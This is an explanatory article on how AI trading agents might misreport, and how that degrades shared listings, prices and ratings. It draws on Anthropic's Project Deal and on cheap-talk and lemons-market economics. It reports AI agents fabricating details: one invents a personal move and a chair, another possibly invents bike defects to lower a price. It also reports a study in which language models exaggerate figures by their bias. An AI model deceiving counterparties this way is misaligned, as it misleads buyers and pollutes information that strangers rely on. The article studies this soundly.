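# Misreporting by AI Agents in Markets and Its Effect on Shared Market Information

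## What trading agents report, and who else relies on it

In commerce, an AI agent is a system built on a language model that searches, bargains, buys or sells for a person or firm, called its principal. (Older market simulations use "agent" for a simple programmed trader.) To do this work, an agent has to describe goods, name prices and answer questions, and it may rate a seller afterwards. Some of these statements matter only to the two sides of a deal, but others go into listings, price histories and ratings that strangers consult for months. A false statement can earn the principal money, so widespread trading by agents could make the information that a whole market shares less reliable. Human traders misled each other long before such agents existed, and much of the evidence comes from them.

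### One sale and the reports it leaves behind

Trading agents make statements about goods and budgets as they negotiate. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a one-week office market in which the AI company's Claude models traded employees' belongings for them. An employee named Rowan wanted a bicycle, and his agent posted a notice saying that any bike would do and that it had up to $100 to spend. Celine's agent offered a folding bike for $75, saying it was about ten years old and needed "a little TLC" but had plenty of life left. Rowan's agent called that price fair for a bike in good shape, but brought up the tires and the latch and offered $55. Celine's agent proposed $65 and Rowan's accepted, without any human stepping in during the negotiation.

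Celine knew what condition the bike was in, but Celine's agent had only what Celine had told Claude in an interview of less than ten minutes. A flattering description raises the price, and Celine keeps the difference. Anthropic called the bike broken when it wrote up the sale. "Broken" and "needs a little TLC" can both be fair descriptions of the same bicycle, so whether the agent shaded the truth depends on what Celine said in the interview. Rowan's agent was the most important reader of the description here, but on an ordinary marketplace other people read listings too, including owners of old folding bikes who are deciding how much to ask for them.

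The haggling concerned reservation prices, which are harder to check. A reservation price is the highest price a buyer would pay or the lowest a seller would accept, and normally only the principal and the agent know it. Rowan's agent revealed its ceiling in its first message, then pleaded that it was a humble cowpoke without much money. This harmed nobody because it was plainly an act. The same plea made seriously can save a buyer several dollars at the seller's expense. Usually only the other side sees such claims, but Anthropic ran its market on Slack, an office messaging system, and let staff watch two of its four parallel versions.

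The sale price, $65, is the hardest of these reports for one party to falsify alone, because the buyer, the seller and the platform operator all know the true figure. Two parties can falsify it together, and so can one person who controls both a buying and a selling account. If that person "sells" a folding bike to himself for $120, the next person who looks up folding bikes will take that as the going rate.

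Project Deal had no public ratings. The employees filled in a survey, then met and swapped their goods. On a commercial marketplace, Rowan or Rowan's agent would leave a score. After a few rides, Rowan knows better than anyone whether the description was honest. But Celine could gain from undeserved praise, a rival seller from an undeserved complaint, and Rowan from a refund if Celine offers one for five stars. The rating is useful only to strangers, because the two people who made the deal already know how it went.

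### What counts as a misreport

A misreport is a report that differs from what the reporter knows in a way that serves the reporter or its principal. Here, what an agent "knows" is the information in its instructions, in its conversation so far, and in the tools it can query, so the definition applies whether or not language models have beliefs.

Honest error is not misreporting. If Celine wrongly believes that the latch works, her agent passes on a falsehood but does not misreport. This difference matters because honest errors tend to fall on both sides of the truth. If a hundred buyers rate a bicycle that deserves three stars, some too generously and some too harshly, the average will still be near three. If sellers buy ten of those hundred ratings at five stars each, the average rises to about 3.2, and it stays there however many ratings are added, as long as sellers keep buying one in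 ten.

Withholding information is different from misreporting it. An agent that knows a bike's latch is broken but mentions only the bike's age has said nothing false. A wary buyer can still ask about the latch, and may well infer something from the agent's silence. If the buyer asks whether the latch locks and the agent says yes, the agent has misreported.

Language models also make things up for no evident reason, which human sellers mostly do not do. A fabrication is a claim with no support in what the agent was given, whether or not it was meant to mislead. In Project Deal, two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog when one of them apologised for a slow reply, saying that life had got busy with a move to a new place and mentioning a conversation-starting chair. Nobody stood to gain financially from inventing the chair. Anthropic suspects that Claude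 was playing the part of a person chatting online.

In the bicycle sale, Rowan's agent said that Celine's agent had mentioned the tires and the latch, but neither appears in the seller's message as Anthropic prints it. An earlier message may have mentioned them, or the buyer's agent may have filled in likely defects for a ten-year-old folding bike or invented them to get the price down. Nobody can tell from one exchange, but with several hundred, a researcher can at least check whether invented details tend to favour the agent's principal. If they help the principal far more often than they hurt, other traders face the same slanted reports that deliberate lying would have produced.

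### Private lies and lies on the record

The information commons consists of the ratings, listings, quotes and recorded prices that many market participants use and any of them can degrade. The comparison to a shared pasture is a little loose, because reading a price history doesn't use it up the way grazing uses up grass. People damage this commons only through the information they add to it.

A false entry in shared market information creates what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction that caused it. Suppose a paid review brings a seller $200 in extra profit, and 5,000 later shoppers each lose 10 cents by choosing a slightly worse product because of it. Together the shoppers lose $500, more than the seller gained, but none of them has reason to investigate a 10-cent loss. Honest competitors also lose sales and may never learn why.

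Lies told inside a negotiation mostly lack this structure. Suppose Celine would sell for as little as $50 and Rowan would pay up to $100. Any price in between leaves both better off, so if Rowan's agent falsely claims that it can go no higher than $55, the lie only moves money from Celine to Rowan. If Celine's minimum is instead $60, the same claim prevents a sale that both of them wanted. Rowan bears part of that loss, which gives buyers some reason not to overdo the bluff. Unlike someone who later reads a rating, Celine can also defend herself by asking questions, waiting for another offer or walking away.

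A bluff between two agents can still affect the shared price history, though. If it works, the bike sells for $55 instead of the $65 that plainer dealing would have produced, and $55 enters the price history. That record is accurate, but it is a worse guide to what folding bikes are worth. One such sale hardly matters, but if buyers' agents regularly out-bluffed sellers' agents, recorded prices would drift down and affect people who never haggled.

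### How far trade between agents has got

The most recent first-hand figures come from *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a running count by Forter, which screens online orders for fraud. (BFCM stands for Black Friday and Cyber Monday, the busiest shopping days of the year in the US.) It counts only orders that an agent handled from finding the product to paying for it. Between November 26 and 30, 2026, such orders on Forter's network were at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. They averaged $218, compared with $98 for direct purchases. In the week to November 29, Meta's agent Muse, which launched in September, placed 53% of them, xAI's Grok 19% and OpenAI's ChatGPT 18%.

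A multiple of 197 mostly reflects a small base a year earlier. Agents' share of all orders would be more useful, but estimates of it disagree. *美国黑五消费* (Huxiu, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site, puts agents at 0.4% of online transactions and 0.2% of their value. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) has agents placing about one Black Friday order in 6,150, a share about 25 times smaller. Huxiu's two shares are also hard to reconcile with the order sizes. If agents spend more than twice as much per order as everyone else, their share of the value should be larger than their share of transactions, but Huxiu's figure is half as large. Both estimates still put agents well below 1% of orders.

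AI plays a much larger part in choosing what to buy than in completing the purchase. According to Manic, more than half of Black Friday shoppers used it to choose. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that traffic to American retail sites from people clicking links in AI services grew 91% in a year. Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than visits from other sources. Agents also do a lot of browsing themselves. Angelo's *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season* (2026) reports that the security company Cheq recorded a hundredfold rise in agent traffic over 45 days. Mousicos's *Agentic AI* (2026) cites data from another security company, HUMAN, in which 84% of requests went to product and search pages. So far, AI systems rely on shared market information as readers far more than they complete trades, and a false listing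 or review can mislead both them and the people they advise.

In the week of November 23, 80% of the agent orders that Forter saw went through a store's ordinary web pages, with the agent clicking and filling in forms as a person would, up from 15% in early September, before Muse. An agent that shops this way works from pages written for human customers. Amazon blocks Muse, Mousicos reports, while Walmart has opened what it calls an Agent Gateway so that customers can use Muse to find its deals, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Turns to Meta’s Muse to Power Black Friday* (2026).

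None of these counts isolates sales in which software agents represented both sides, as they did for Rowan and Celine. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) observed in *Magentic Marketplace* that existing shopping agents assume the business has no agent of its own. The researchers expect trade between agents to be useful because each side lacks information the other could easily provide. A customer's agent does not know which businesses can fill a request or at what price, and a business's agent does not know the customer's budget or tastes. Because each agent lacks this information, the other can profit by answering falsely.

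Several technical standards already exist for such trade.

- Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to outside tools.
- Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) carries messages from one agent to another.
- OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) lets ChatGPT buy through a checkout that the store hands over to it.
- Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) does the same for Google's agents.
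- Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which over 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal helped develop, handles payments that an agent starts, using cryptographically signed "mandates".

Other schemes let an agent prove its identity to a store, and some developers want to keep registries of agents on blockchains. A valid signature is good evidence of who sent a message or authorised a payment, but it gives no evidence of whether the agent's claims about a product, such as a bicycle's latch, are true.

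### What different kinds of evidence can show

Because there is so little trade between agents to observe, most knowledge about their misreporting comes from other sources. Economic theorists specify what each side wants and knows, then derive how much a sensible reader could learn from a self-interested report and under what conditions it is worth heeding. These results cannot be used to predict how often a language model will lie, and shoppers and shopping agents may not read reports as carefully as the theory assumes.

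Studies of existing marketplaces involve real money and real victims, but researchers usually can't tell which reports are true. Fake reviews aren't labeled, so researchers rely on those that a platform caught or that they could watch sellers buying, and undetected ones may look different. For agents, even basic tracking is missing. PYMNTS Intelligence's *The Agent Advantage* found that 90% of merchants see signs of AI shopping, but that none of those selling through their own sites or apps can consistently trace an AI-driven visit to a purchase.

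An experimenter, by contrast, can tell a model that the latch is broken, ask it to sell the bike, and identify every false statement exactly. The experimenter can also vary the incentive, the instructions or the model one at a time. But a model in a short game has no customers to lose, and results soon become outdated. By April 2026, Anthropic was already describing the best model in its December market as "then-frontier". That market involved real goods, which is rare, but the participants were colleagues, and Anthropic did not try to make it especially competitive or adversarial.

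Researchers can study the externality in simulated markets, which, unlike a single negotiation or a two-player game, can include many readers and run long enough for it to appear. They can plant a false rating, follow each later purchase it influences, and rerun the same market without it. But the results depend on the builder's assumptions. Bansal and colleagues filled their simulated marketplace with invented customers, Mexican restaurants and contractors, which kept the experiments safe and repeatable but left open how far the results apply to real shops. Small design choices can also bias the results. If simulated buyers never complain, share their experiences or switch sellers, lying will look more profitable than it would among buyers who do.

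## When costless messages carry information: cheap-talk theory

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, nobody can check it and it binds nobody. An example is a shop's agent telling a customer's agent that a bicycle "would suit you perfectly". Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, think a buyer would be too hasty to ignore such a message. The message itself changes nobody's payoff, but the listener acts on it, and a misinformed listener may do something that is bad for the speaker too.

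They imagine a job applicant, Sally, whom a company called Rayco could give a demanding job or an undemanding one. If she would be bored in the undemanding job when her ability is high and miserable in the demanding one when it is low, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim.

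Celine, selling her folding bike in Anthropic's office market, was more like the second Sally, because she gained from a flattering description whatever the bike's condition. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) lists a sender who always wants the same action as one case in which no costless message can be informative. Much commercial advice falls between the two Sallys, because a shop wants to sell something a little better than the customer needs but doesn't want it returned.

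### The Crawford–Sobel model

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens in between. Suppose a shop's agent (the sender) is advising a customer (the receiver) on what size of battery to buy for an electric bike. The agent can work out the best size, t, from the customer's route. Sizes are on a scale from 0 to 1, and the customer knows only that every value of t is equally likely. The agent sends a message, and the customer then buys a battery of size a.

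The customer's loss is (a − t)², where a is the size of the battery they buy and t is the best size for them, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The shop earns more on bigger batteries but has to take back ones that are far too heavy, so it wants the customer to buy a battery that is larger than the best one by b, the sender's bias. The shop's loss is therefore (a − t − b)². Both the shop and the customer know b.

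Full honesty cannot last if b is positive. Suppose b is 0.04, the best size is 0.50, and the customer believes every number. The shop's agent will say 0.54. If the customer expects this and subtracts 0.04, the agent will say 0.58, and the agent can add back whatever the customer subtracts. A secret code would also fail, because if every t had its own message, the customer would decode it and buy t, so the agent would gain by sending the message for t + b.

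Farrell and Rabin point out that this chase assumes precise messages. Suppose the customer responds to only a few kinds of statement, such as "small", "medium" and "large". The agent can then no longer exaggerate by 0.04. It has to exaggerate by at least a whole category, which may be more than it wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium of their model, the agent divides the scale into intervals and reveals only which one contains t. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by departing alone.) Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

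The lengths of the intervals follow from the shop's temptation at the boundaries. Take two neighbouring intervals, one from x to y and the next from y to z. A customer who learns only that t lies in the first buys the middle size, (x + y)/2. In the second, the customer buys (y + z)/2. If t is exactly y, the agent must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise agents with t slightly to one side of y would switch. The shop's favourite size at that point is y + b, and it is indifferent only if y + b lies halfway between the two purchases:

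y + b = ½ [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

z − y = (y − x) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the shortest has length L and there are N of them, the lengths add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, gives the largest possible number as the smallest integer greater than or equal to

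−½ + ½ √(1 + 2/b)

At a bias of 0.25 or more, this number is 1, and the agent can convey nothing.

With b = 0.04, the formula gives 3.07 before rounding up, so there can be four intervals. Their lengths are 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49, which puts the boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. A customer who hears the top message knows only that the best size is between 0.51 and 1, and buys 0.755. With b = 0.12, there are only two intervals, 0.26 and 0.74 long.

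Within an interval of length L the average squared error is L²/12, and t falls in that interval with probability L, so the interval contributes L³/12 to the customer's average loss. These contributions add up to about 0.013 for the four intervals and about 0.035 for the two. A customer who learned nothing and always bought 0.5 would lose an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. Advice from the mildly biased shop therefore removes 84% of that loss, and advice from the more biased shop removes 58%.

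| Bias | Number of intervals | Interval lengths | Customer's loss | Shop's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0849 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.0224 | 0.0240 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 0.173, 0.333, 0.493 | 0.0135 | 0.0151 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0977 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |

Because the shop is biased upwards, the intervals are shorter at the low end of the scale. The customer can learn quite precisely that a small battery will do, but a recommendation of a big one covers half the scale or more. None of these messages has to be false. For example, "You need something between 0.51 and 1" is true whenever the agent sends it in equilibrium. A researcher who counted lies in this market might find none, even though the customer loses information because the shop would exaggerate if it could.

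### Babbling, and why theory does not pick the outcome

The table lists four equilibria for a bias of 0.04. In the one with a single interval, the customer ignores the agent and buys 0.5. The agent's messages have no effect, so it may as well send them at random, and the customer is right to ignore random messages. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Every cheap-talk game has one, even the game with the first Sally, who has no reason to lie.

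Game theorists normally rule out implausible equilibria by asking what a listener should conclude from a message that no sender would send in equilibrium. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, explain why this fails for cheap talk. A sender who is babbling, or sending messages that carry no information, can use every available message some of the time, so no message is unexpected. The usual tests also rely on differences in what messages cost to send, and cheap-talk messages are all costless.

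Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most intervals because, before the sender learns t, both sides prefer it to all the others. Once the sender knows t, it may prefer a different equilibrium. If t is 0.50, the mildly biased shop would like the customer to buy 0.54. The customer buys 0.5 under babbling but only 0.345 with four intervals, so the shop would prefer babbling.

Farrell and Rabin appeal to ordinary language instead. People who share a language start from the literal meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it, so Rayco would have to misunderstand plain English to ignore the first Sally. But Farrell and Rabin also think talk can convey less than incentives allow. In another of their examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she reveals it, Rayco hires her for that task at a modest wage, but if she keeps quiet,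 Rayco's best choice is to hire her as a well-paid manager who picks the task herself. She reveals everything in one equilibrium, but it requires Rayco to interpret "I won't tell you" as the name of one of the tasks. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd and expect her to say nothing.

The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007) cover a narrower test called "no incentive to separate". It rejects an equilibrium if the sender with the lowest t would rather prove what it knows than send its equilibrium message. In the battery example, a shop with t = 0 and a bias of 0.04 wants to sell 0.04. If it could prove that t was 0, the customer would buy 0, missing the shop's target by 0.04. With three intervals, the customer buys about 0.087 and misses by 0.047, so the shop would rather prove the truth. With four, the customer buys 0.005 and misses by only 0.035, so it would rather send the message. Of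 the four equilibria, only the finest passes. The test is reasonable, but it adds an assumption about behaviour. If two agents had got used to ignoring each other, neither could do better by changing its behaviour alone.

### When lying costs something

Real senders often lose something by lying, through fines, the work of forging records, or discomfort. Kartik adds such a loss to the same model. The sender now reports an exact figure r and loses k(r − t)², so the loss grows faster as the lie gets larger, and a higher k increases it for every lie.

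The result is inflated language that the receiver can read. Customers expect exaggeration and mark every claim down, so a shop that told the plain truth would persuade them that t was lower than it is. The agent has to exaggerate merely to be understood correctly. It stops where a slightly higher claim would gain as much from the customer's response as it would add to the cost of lying, which gives a differential equation for the claim:

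dr/dt = b / [k(r − t)]

With b = 0.12 and k = 0.25, for example, a shop whose customer needs a battery of 0.30 will claim about 0.66, and the customer, who knows how much shops exaggerate, will buy 0.30. But the scale ends at 1, so every shop whose customer needs more than about 0.56 makes the maximum claim, and the customer cannot tell these cases apart. The customer's average loss is then about 0.007, a fifth of what it is when lying carries no penalty. Claims approach the truth as k grows, and more shops make the maximum claim as it shrinks.

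How much a sender reveals depends heavily on whether the scale has an upper limit. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, studied a scale without one and found equilibria in which the sender reveals everything, since there is always a higher number to claim. Price forecasts have no obvious maximum, but star ratings stop at five, so this theory predicts that many products will cluster at five stars, where shoppers cannot tell them apart, and that lower ratings will distinguish products better.

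Senders may also face a cost for departing from a private standard rather than from the truth. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, gives the example of an analyst who has to defend a price target against the firm's own valuation model, which clients never see. An agent whose operator scores it against an internal checklist would be in a similar position. Bertomeu shows that even a very small cost of this kind can bring the receiver close to full knowledge. The sender inflates its reports so much that the quirks of its private standard become comparatively small, and it bears the cost of that inflation. If the cost is exactly zero, the model reduces to cheap talk. When sender and receiver want nearly the same thing, both do better with cheap talk, because private standards add noise to communication that was already fairly precise.

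### Readers who believe what they are told

So far, nobody has been fooled. The receiver knows the bias, corrects for it, and on average buys the right battery. Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, let a fraction α of receivers take the message literally. The sender cannot tell which kind it faces. On a scale without limits, there is then an equilibrium in which it reports

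t + b/α

Sophisticated customers subtract b/α from the shop's claim and learn t exactly. Naive customers buy far too much, even more than the shop wants, which keeps the shop from exaggerating further. A higher claim would bring sophisticated customers closer to the shop's target but push naive ones further past it, and these two effects cancel when the exaggeration is b/α.

If the agent's bias b is 0.04 and a fifth of customers are naive, the agent adds 0.20 to every figure. If a consumer group then teaches half of the naive customers to be suspicious, the naive share falls to a tenth and the exaggeration doubles to 0.40. The customers who remain naive make errors twice as large. If the scale has a maximum, the larger exaggeration also reaches it sooner, so the reports fully reveal the true value over a smaller part of the scale. Ottaviani and Squintani therefore warn that educating naive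 customers can reduce the information that everyone receives. Reducing the agent's bias does not have this side effect in their model.

A sender can also gain from its bias when some readers are naive. Kartik and colleagues consider a sender who cares about the average response of a whole market, as a stock analyst might. In their equilibrium, sophisticated readers work out the truth, but naive readers overshoot the sender's ideal response by just enough to bring the average to it. If all readers were sophisticated, a bank would want to separate its analysts from its salespeople voluntarily, because the conflict of interest would only make its advice less credible. When some are naive, the bank gains from the conflict and may not separate the two groups until a regulator forces it to.

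An agent that fabricates details usually does not know the truth itself. *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) studies a cheap-talk game in which the sender may be uninformed but sends a message anyway. The possibility that the sender is uninformed can sometimes leave the receiver better off. It makes some messages less trustworthy, which changes what an informed sender can gain by exaggerating and can lead it to reveal more. It would be risky to count on this benefit, because it depends on receivers knowing how often the sender is making things up.

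### Several senders, several readers

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that if two advisers both know everything and the question has more than one part, a receiver who consults both can generally learn the full truth, however large the conflicts of interest.

Suppose a customer must choose both a battery and a frame. One shop earns more on large batteries and has no stake in the frame, while another earns more on large frames and has no stake in the battery. The customer asks the first shop only about the frame and the second only about the battery, and neither gains by lying. Real advisers' interests rarely divide so neatly, but this approach can still work if their biases point in different directions. Each adviser then agrees with the customer about some combination of the two choices, and the customer lets the adviser influence only that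 combination.

Full revelation is fragile, however. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008) showed that if the possible states are bounded, as they are on any finite scale, full revelation can fail when the advisers have large biases that do not point in similar directions. When two reports contradict each other, the customer needs a response that punishes both advisers, and the feasible range may not contain one. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, requires that an equilibrium survive small errors in what the advisers observe. Under this requirement, the advisers again reveal only the interval in which the state lies, and the best advisers to consult are those with small, opposite biases. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, find that with two advisers, whenever full revelation is possible, it can be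 achieved with only small punishments for small discrepancies, even if the customer is unsure how the advisers are biased. Vespa and Wilson (2016) found that partial information is the norm in the laboratory.

All of this assumes that the advisers do not coordinate. Two agents working for the same seller, or two sellers who have agreed on what to say, amount to a single sender.

Adding readers can also make a sender more honest. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons in which one sender can address two receivers privately or in public. A firm might want investors to think its costs are low and a regulator to think they are high. In private it would lie to both. In public, a lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other, so the truth may be its best choice. But a sender who would be frank with one receiver in private may keep quiet in public because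 of who else is listening. In the model, a sender that could be truthful to each receiver privately could also be truthful in public, but being able to be truthful in public doesn't guarantee the same in private. This is mildly encouraging for public listings, provided that the readers want different things, whereas buyers of the same bicycle all give the seller similar incentives.

### A reputation for honesty

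A sender who expects to deal with the same people again can lose future profits by lying. Suppose a trusted agent earns $4 more on each sale than a distrusted one, and after each sale there is a 90% chance of another. Its reputation is then worth $4 × 0.9/0.1, or $36, so it should not tell a lie that would earn it $30 if customers are sure to discover it. If the chance of another sale is only 80%, its reputation is worth $16 and the same lie is profitable.

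In Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), the receiver does not know whether the sender is a friend with the same interests or an enemy with opposite ones. An enemy tells the truth for a while, because accurate reports on small matters make it look like a friend. When enough is at stake, it lies, and the receiver stops believing it. So a record of accurate reports is evidence that a sender can be trusted, but that evidence is weakest for unusually large transactions, where the buyer most needs it.

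Concern for reputation can also make an honest adviser lie. In Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), the adviser wants what the decision-maker wants but fears being mistaken for a biased adviser. For example, a shopping agent that takes no commission might find that the most expensive bike is the best choice for a customer. Because an agent on commission would also recommend that bike, the honest agent may protect its reputation by suggesting a cheaper one that suits the customer less well. If the adviser cares enough about its future influence, its current advice conveys no information.

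Doubt about a sender's motives has one benefit even in a single meeting. Ottaviani and Squintani describe a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the sender may or may not be biased upwards. Low reports are fully credible because a biased sender would never want to make them, and only high reports are vague. For example, a buyer can believe a shop's agent that says the cheapest battery will do.

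### Claims that buyers can check

In cheap talk, the sender can say anything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate 1981 papers, studied the opposite extreme, in which the sender can stay silent but cannot lie, because others can verify what it says. Even a sender with a very large bias then ends up revealing everything.

Suppose a marketplace lets sellers of used bikes attach an inspection report that is free and impossible to forge. Condition runs from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and buyers pay in proportion to the condition they expect. If buyers assumed that a bike without a report was average, at 0.5, every seller with a better bike would attach one. The bikes still without a report would then average 0.25, so every seller with a bike above 0.25 would attach one too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until buyers take a missing report to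 mean the worst possible bike.

The argument extends to vague claims. Kartik shows that a buyer can treat a verifiable statement such as "at least 0.3" as meaning exactly 0.3, since a seller who could have claimed more would have done so. In Kartik's model, when the sender's bias is large, the receiver learns nothing if lying is costless and everything as the cost of lying becomes prohibitive.

Unravelling stops early if disclosure costs money. If the inspection lowers a seller's proceeds by 0.1 on the same scale, sellers below 0.2 do better to stay silent, because silent bikes then average 0.1 and these sellers would net less than that after paying for the report. Unravelling also stops early if some sellers have nothing to disclose. If one seller in five doesn't know the bike's condition, buyers can't tell whether a silent seller is uninformed or is withholding bad news. They therefore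 value a silent bike at about 0.31, and every informed seller below that level stays silent. This could easily happen with AI agents, since a seller who leaves the broken latch out of the instructions gets an agent that can truthfully say it doesn't know.

Buyers also have to be suspicious enough. Deversi and co-authors studied senders who can state a true range instead of an exact value to a reader who may be naive. The sender's best strategy is to state a range with a low end that rules out worse senders and a flatteringly high top end. Senders in the experiment did this, and some readers were systematically misled. When the experimenters required exact figures, senders disclosed less often, but information flow improved overall, and naive readers gained most.

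### What the seller loses

If the shop's agent and the customer's agent both played the Crawford–Sobel game well, their conversation would sound evasive. The shop's agent would know that the best size was 0.62 but say only that the customer needed a fairly large battery. The customer would then buy 0.755, a larger battery than either the customer or the shop wanted. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues found in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) that language models in the sender's position mostly state the exact figure plus their bias rather than giving a vague answer.

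The shop's average loss always equals the customer's loss plus b². With a bias of 0.04, the shop's loss is 0.0148. If the shop could bind its agent to report t exactly, and customers knew it, the customer would lose nothing and the shop would lose only b², which is 0.0016, or about a ninth as much. With a bias of 0.12, the shop's loss would fall from 0.0496 to 0.0144. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, also notes that a sender who cannot commit to the truth sometimes does worse than one who can.

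The customer might even do better to let the shop choose. The shop would pick t + b, giving the customer a loss of 0.0016 with the smaller bias, compared with 0.0132 from vague advice. Kartik cites Wouter Dessein's result that, in this model, delegating the decision beats cheap talk whenever cheap talk is informative. A cost of lying can reverse the comparison. With a bias of 0.12 and k = 0.25, the customer's loss is about 0.007 with advice, half the 0.0144 from delegating.

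The shop and its customers would therefore both gain from an agent that could not lie, but the shop has little reason to supply one unless customers can tell that it cannot lie. On any single sale, an agent that customers already trusted would do even better by adding 0.04.

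## How false reports reduce what everyone else can learn

Customers who cannot tell an honest seller's agent from a dishonest one will offer both the same price. In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) found that this can leave honest sellers with no market.

### How false labels can end trade

Suppose used bicycles are worth between $0 and $200 to their owners, with every value equally likely, and each bike is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner. Any bike could then be sold at a price that leaves both sides better off. Each owner knows what their bike is worth, but buyers know only the range. Sellers can exaggerate without penalty, so buyers learn nothing from their descriptions.

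If the going price is $150, only owners who value their bikes at less than that will sell. Those bikes are worth an average of $75 to their owners and $112.50 to buyers, so nobody will pay $150. If the price falls to $112.50, the better bikes leave the market, and the rest are worth about $84 on average to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so no bikes are sold, even though the average bike is worth $50 more to buyers than to its owner. Akerlof's own example uses cars, with the same proportions.

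Now suppose an honest inspector labels every bike worth more than $100 to its owner as "good". Buyers value the average good bike at $225, which is more than any owner's minimum price, so all the good bikes sell. If there are plenty of buyers, competition pushes the price to $225. The unlabelled bikes still don't sell.

Finally, let some owners of bad bikes obtain the label dishonestly. Buyers know how many do this, but not which ones.

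| Share of bad bikes with a false "good" label | Price of a labelled bike | Good bikes that sell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $225 | All |
| 10% | $211 | All |
| 20% | $200 | All |
| 25% | $150 | Half |
| More than 25% | No price works | None |

At 10%, buyers lose nothing on average because they have lowered their offers, so honest owners get $14 less per bike. Total gains from trade rise slightly, since a few bad bikes now go to riders who value them more than their owners did. Past 20%, the owners of the best bikes start to keep them, which lowers the average quality of the bikes for sale and then the price. Past 25%, trade stops. Someone watching this market while the share rose from 5% to 20% would see prices fall slightly and might conclude that false labels were a minor problem.

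Akerlof counts this lost trade as a cost of dishonesty, in addition to what cheated buyers lose. When buyers judge quality by a group average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group, so an individual seller gains by supplying something worse. Complete market collapse is an extreme case, because merchants who can recognise and guarantee quality can profit from the gap between what buyers would pay and what owners would accept. But Akerlof warns that institutions that do this can become powerful and cause problems of their own.

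### Reading ratings when some are fake

Unlike an inspector's single label on a bike, reviews accumulate, so a patient reader can judge a product statistically. Suppose 80% of real buyers give good products positive reviews, and 40% give them to bad products. By a standard approximation, a reader then needs about 14 reviews to have at most a 5% chance of misjudging either kind.

If 30% of every product's reviews are positive fakes, and readers know this, the rate of positive reviews becomes 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 86%, for good products and 58% for bad ones. The two rates are now closer together, so the reader needs about 25 reviews to tell good products from bad. If the reader could spot the fakes and delete them, 20 reviews, including the fakes, would be enough. So a little over half of the increase comes from fakes replacing real reviews, and the rest from not knowing which reviews are fake.

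The outcome also depends heavily on who buys the fakes.

| Who buys positive fakes | Positive reviews, good product | Positive reviews, bad product | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 40% | 14 |
| Every seller, 30% of reviews | 86% | 58% | 25 |
| Only sellers of good products, 30% | 86% | 40% | 9 |
| Only sellers of bad products, 30% | 80% | 58% | 45 |
| Only sellers of bad products, two-thirds | 80% | 80% | No number is enough |

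In the last row, a bad product with 30 real reviews, 12 of them positive, gets 60 fake positive ones. It then has 72 positive reviews out of 90, the same rate as a good product with only real reviews.

Usually some sellers cheat and others don't, and readers can't tell which. Suppose half of all products are good and have honest reviews. Of the bad products, half also have honest reviews, and the other half have reviews that are two-thirds fake. A reader who sees 80% positive reviews can be only two-thirds sure that the product is good. Reading a thousand reviews doesn't change this, even if the reader knows exactly how common fakes are in the market as a whole. Readers can make up for a known and uniform share of fakes by reading more reviews, but not for one that is hidden and varies between sellers. Economists who study misreporting disagree mainly about which of these situations is typical.

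### Distortions that readers expect

In Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns (1999), employers judge a manager's ability from results that also depend on effort and luck. The manager works harder to look more able. Employers expect this and subtract the usual effect of effort, so they are no worse informed. The manager still has to keep up the effort, because employers would subtract the same amount from weaker results and take them as a sign of low ability. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) fixed mathematical errors in the model without qualitatively changing its results.

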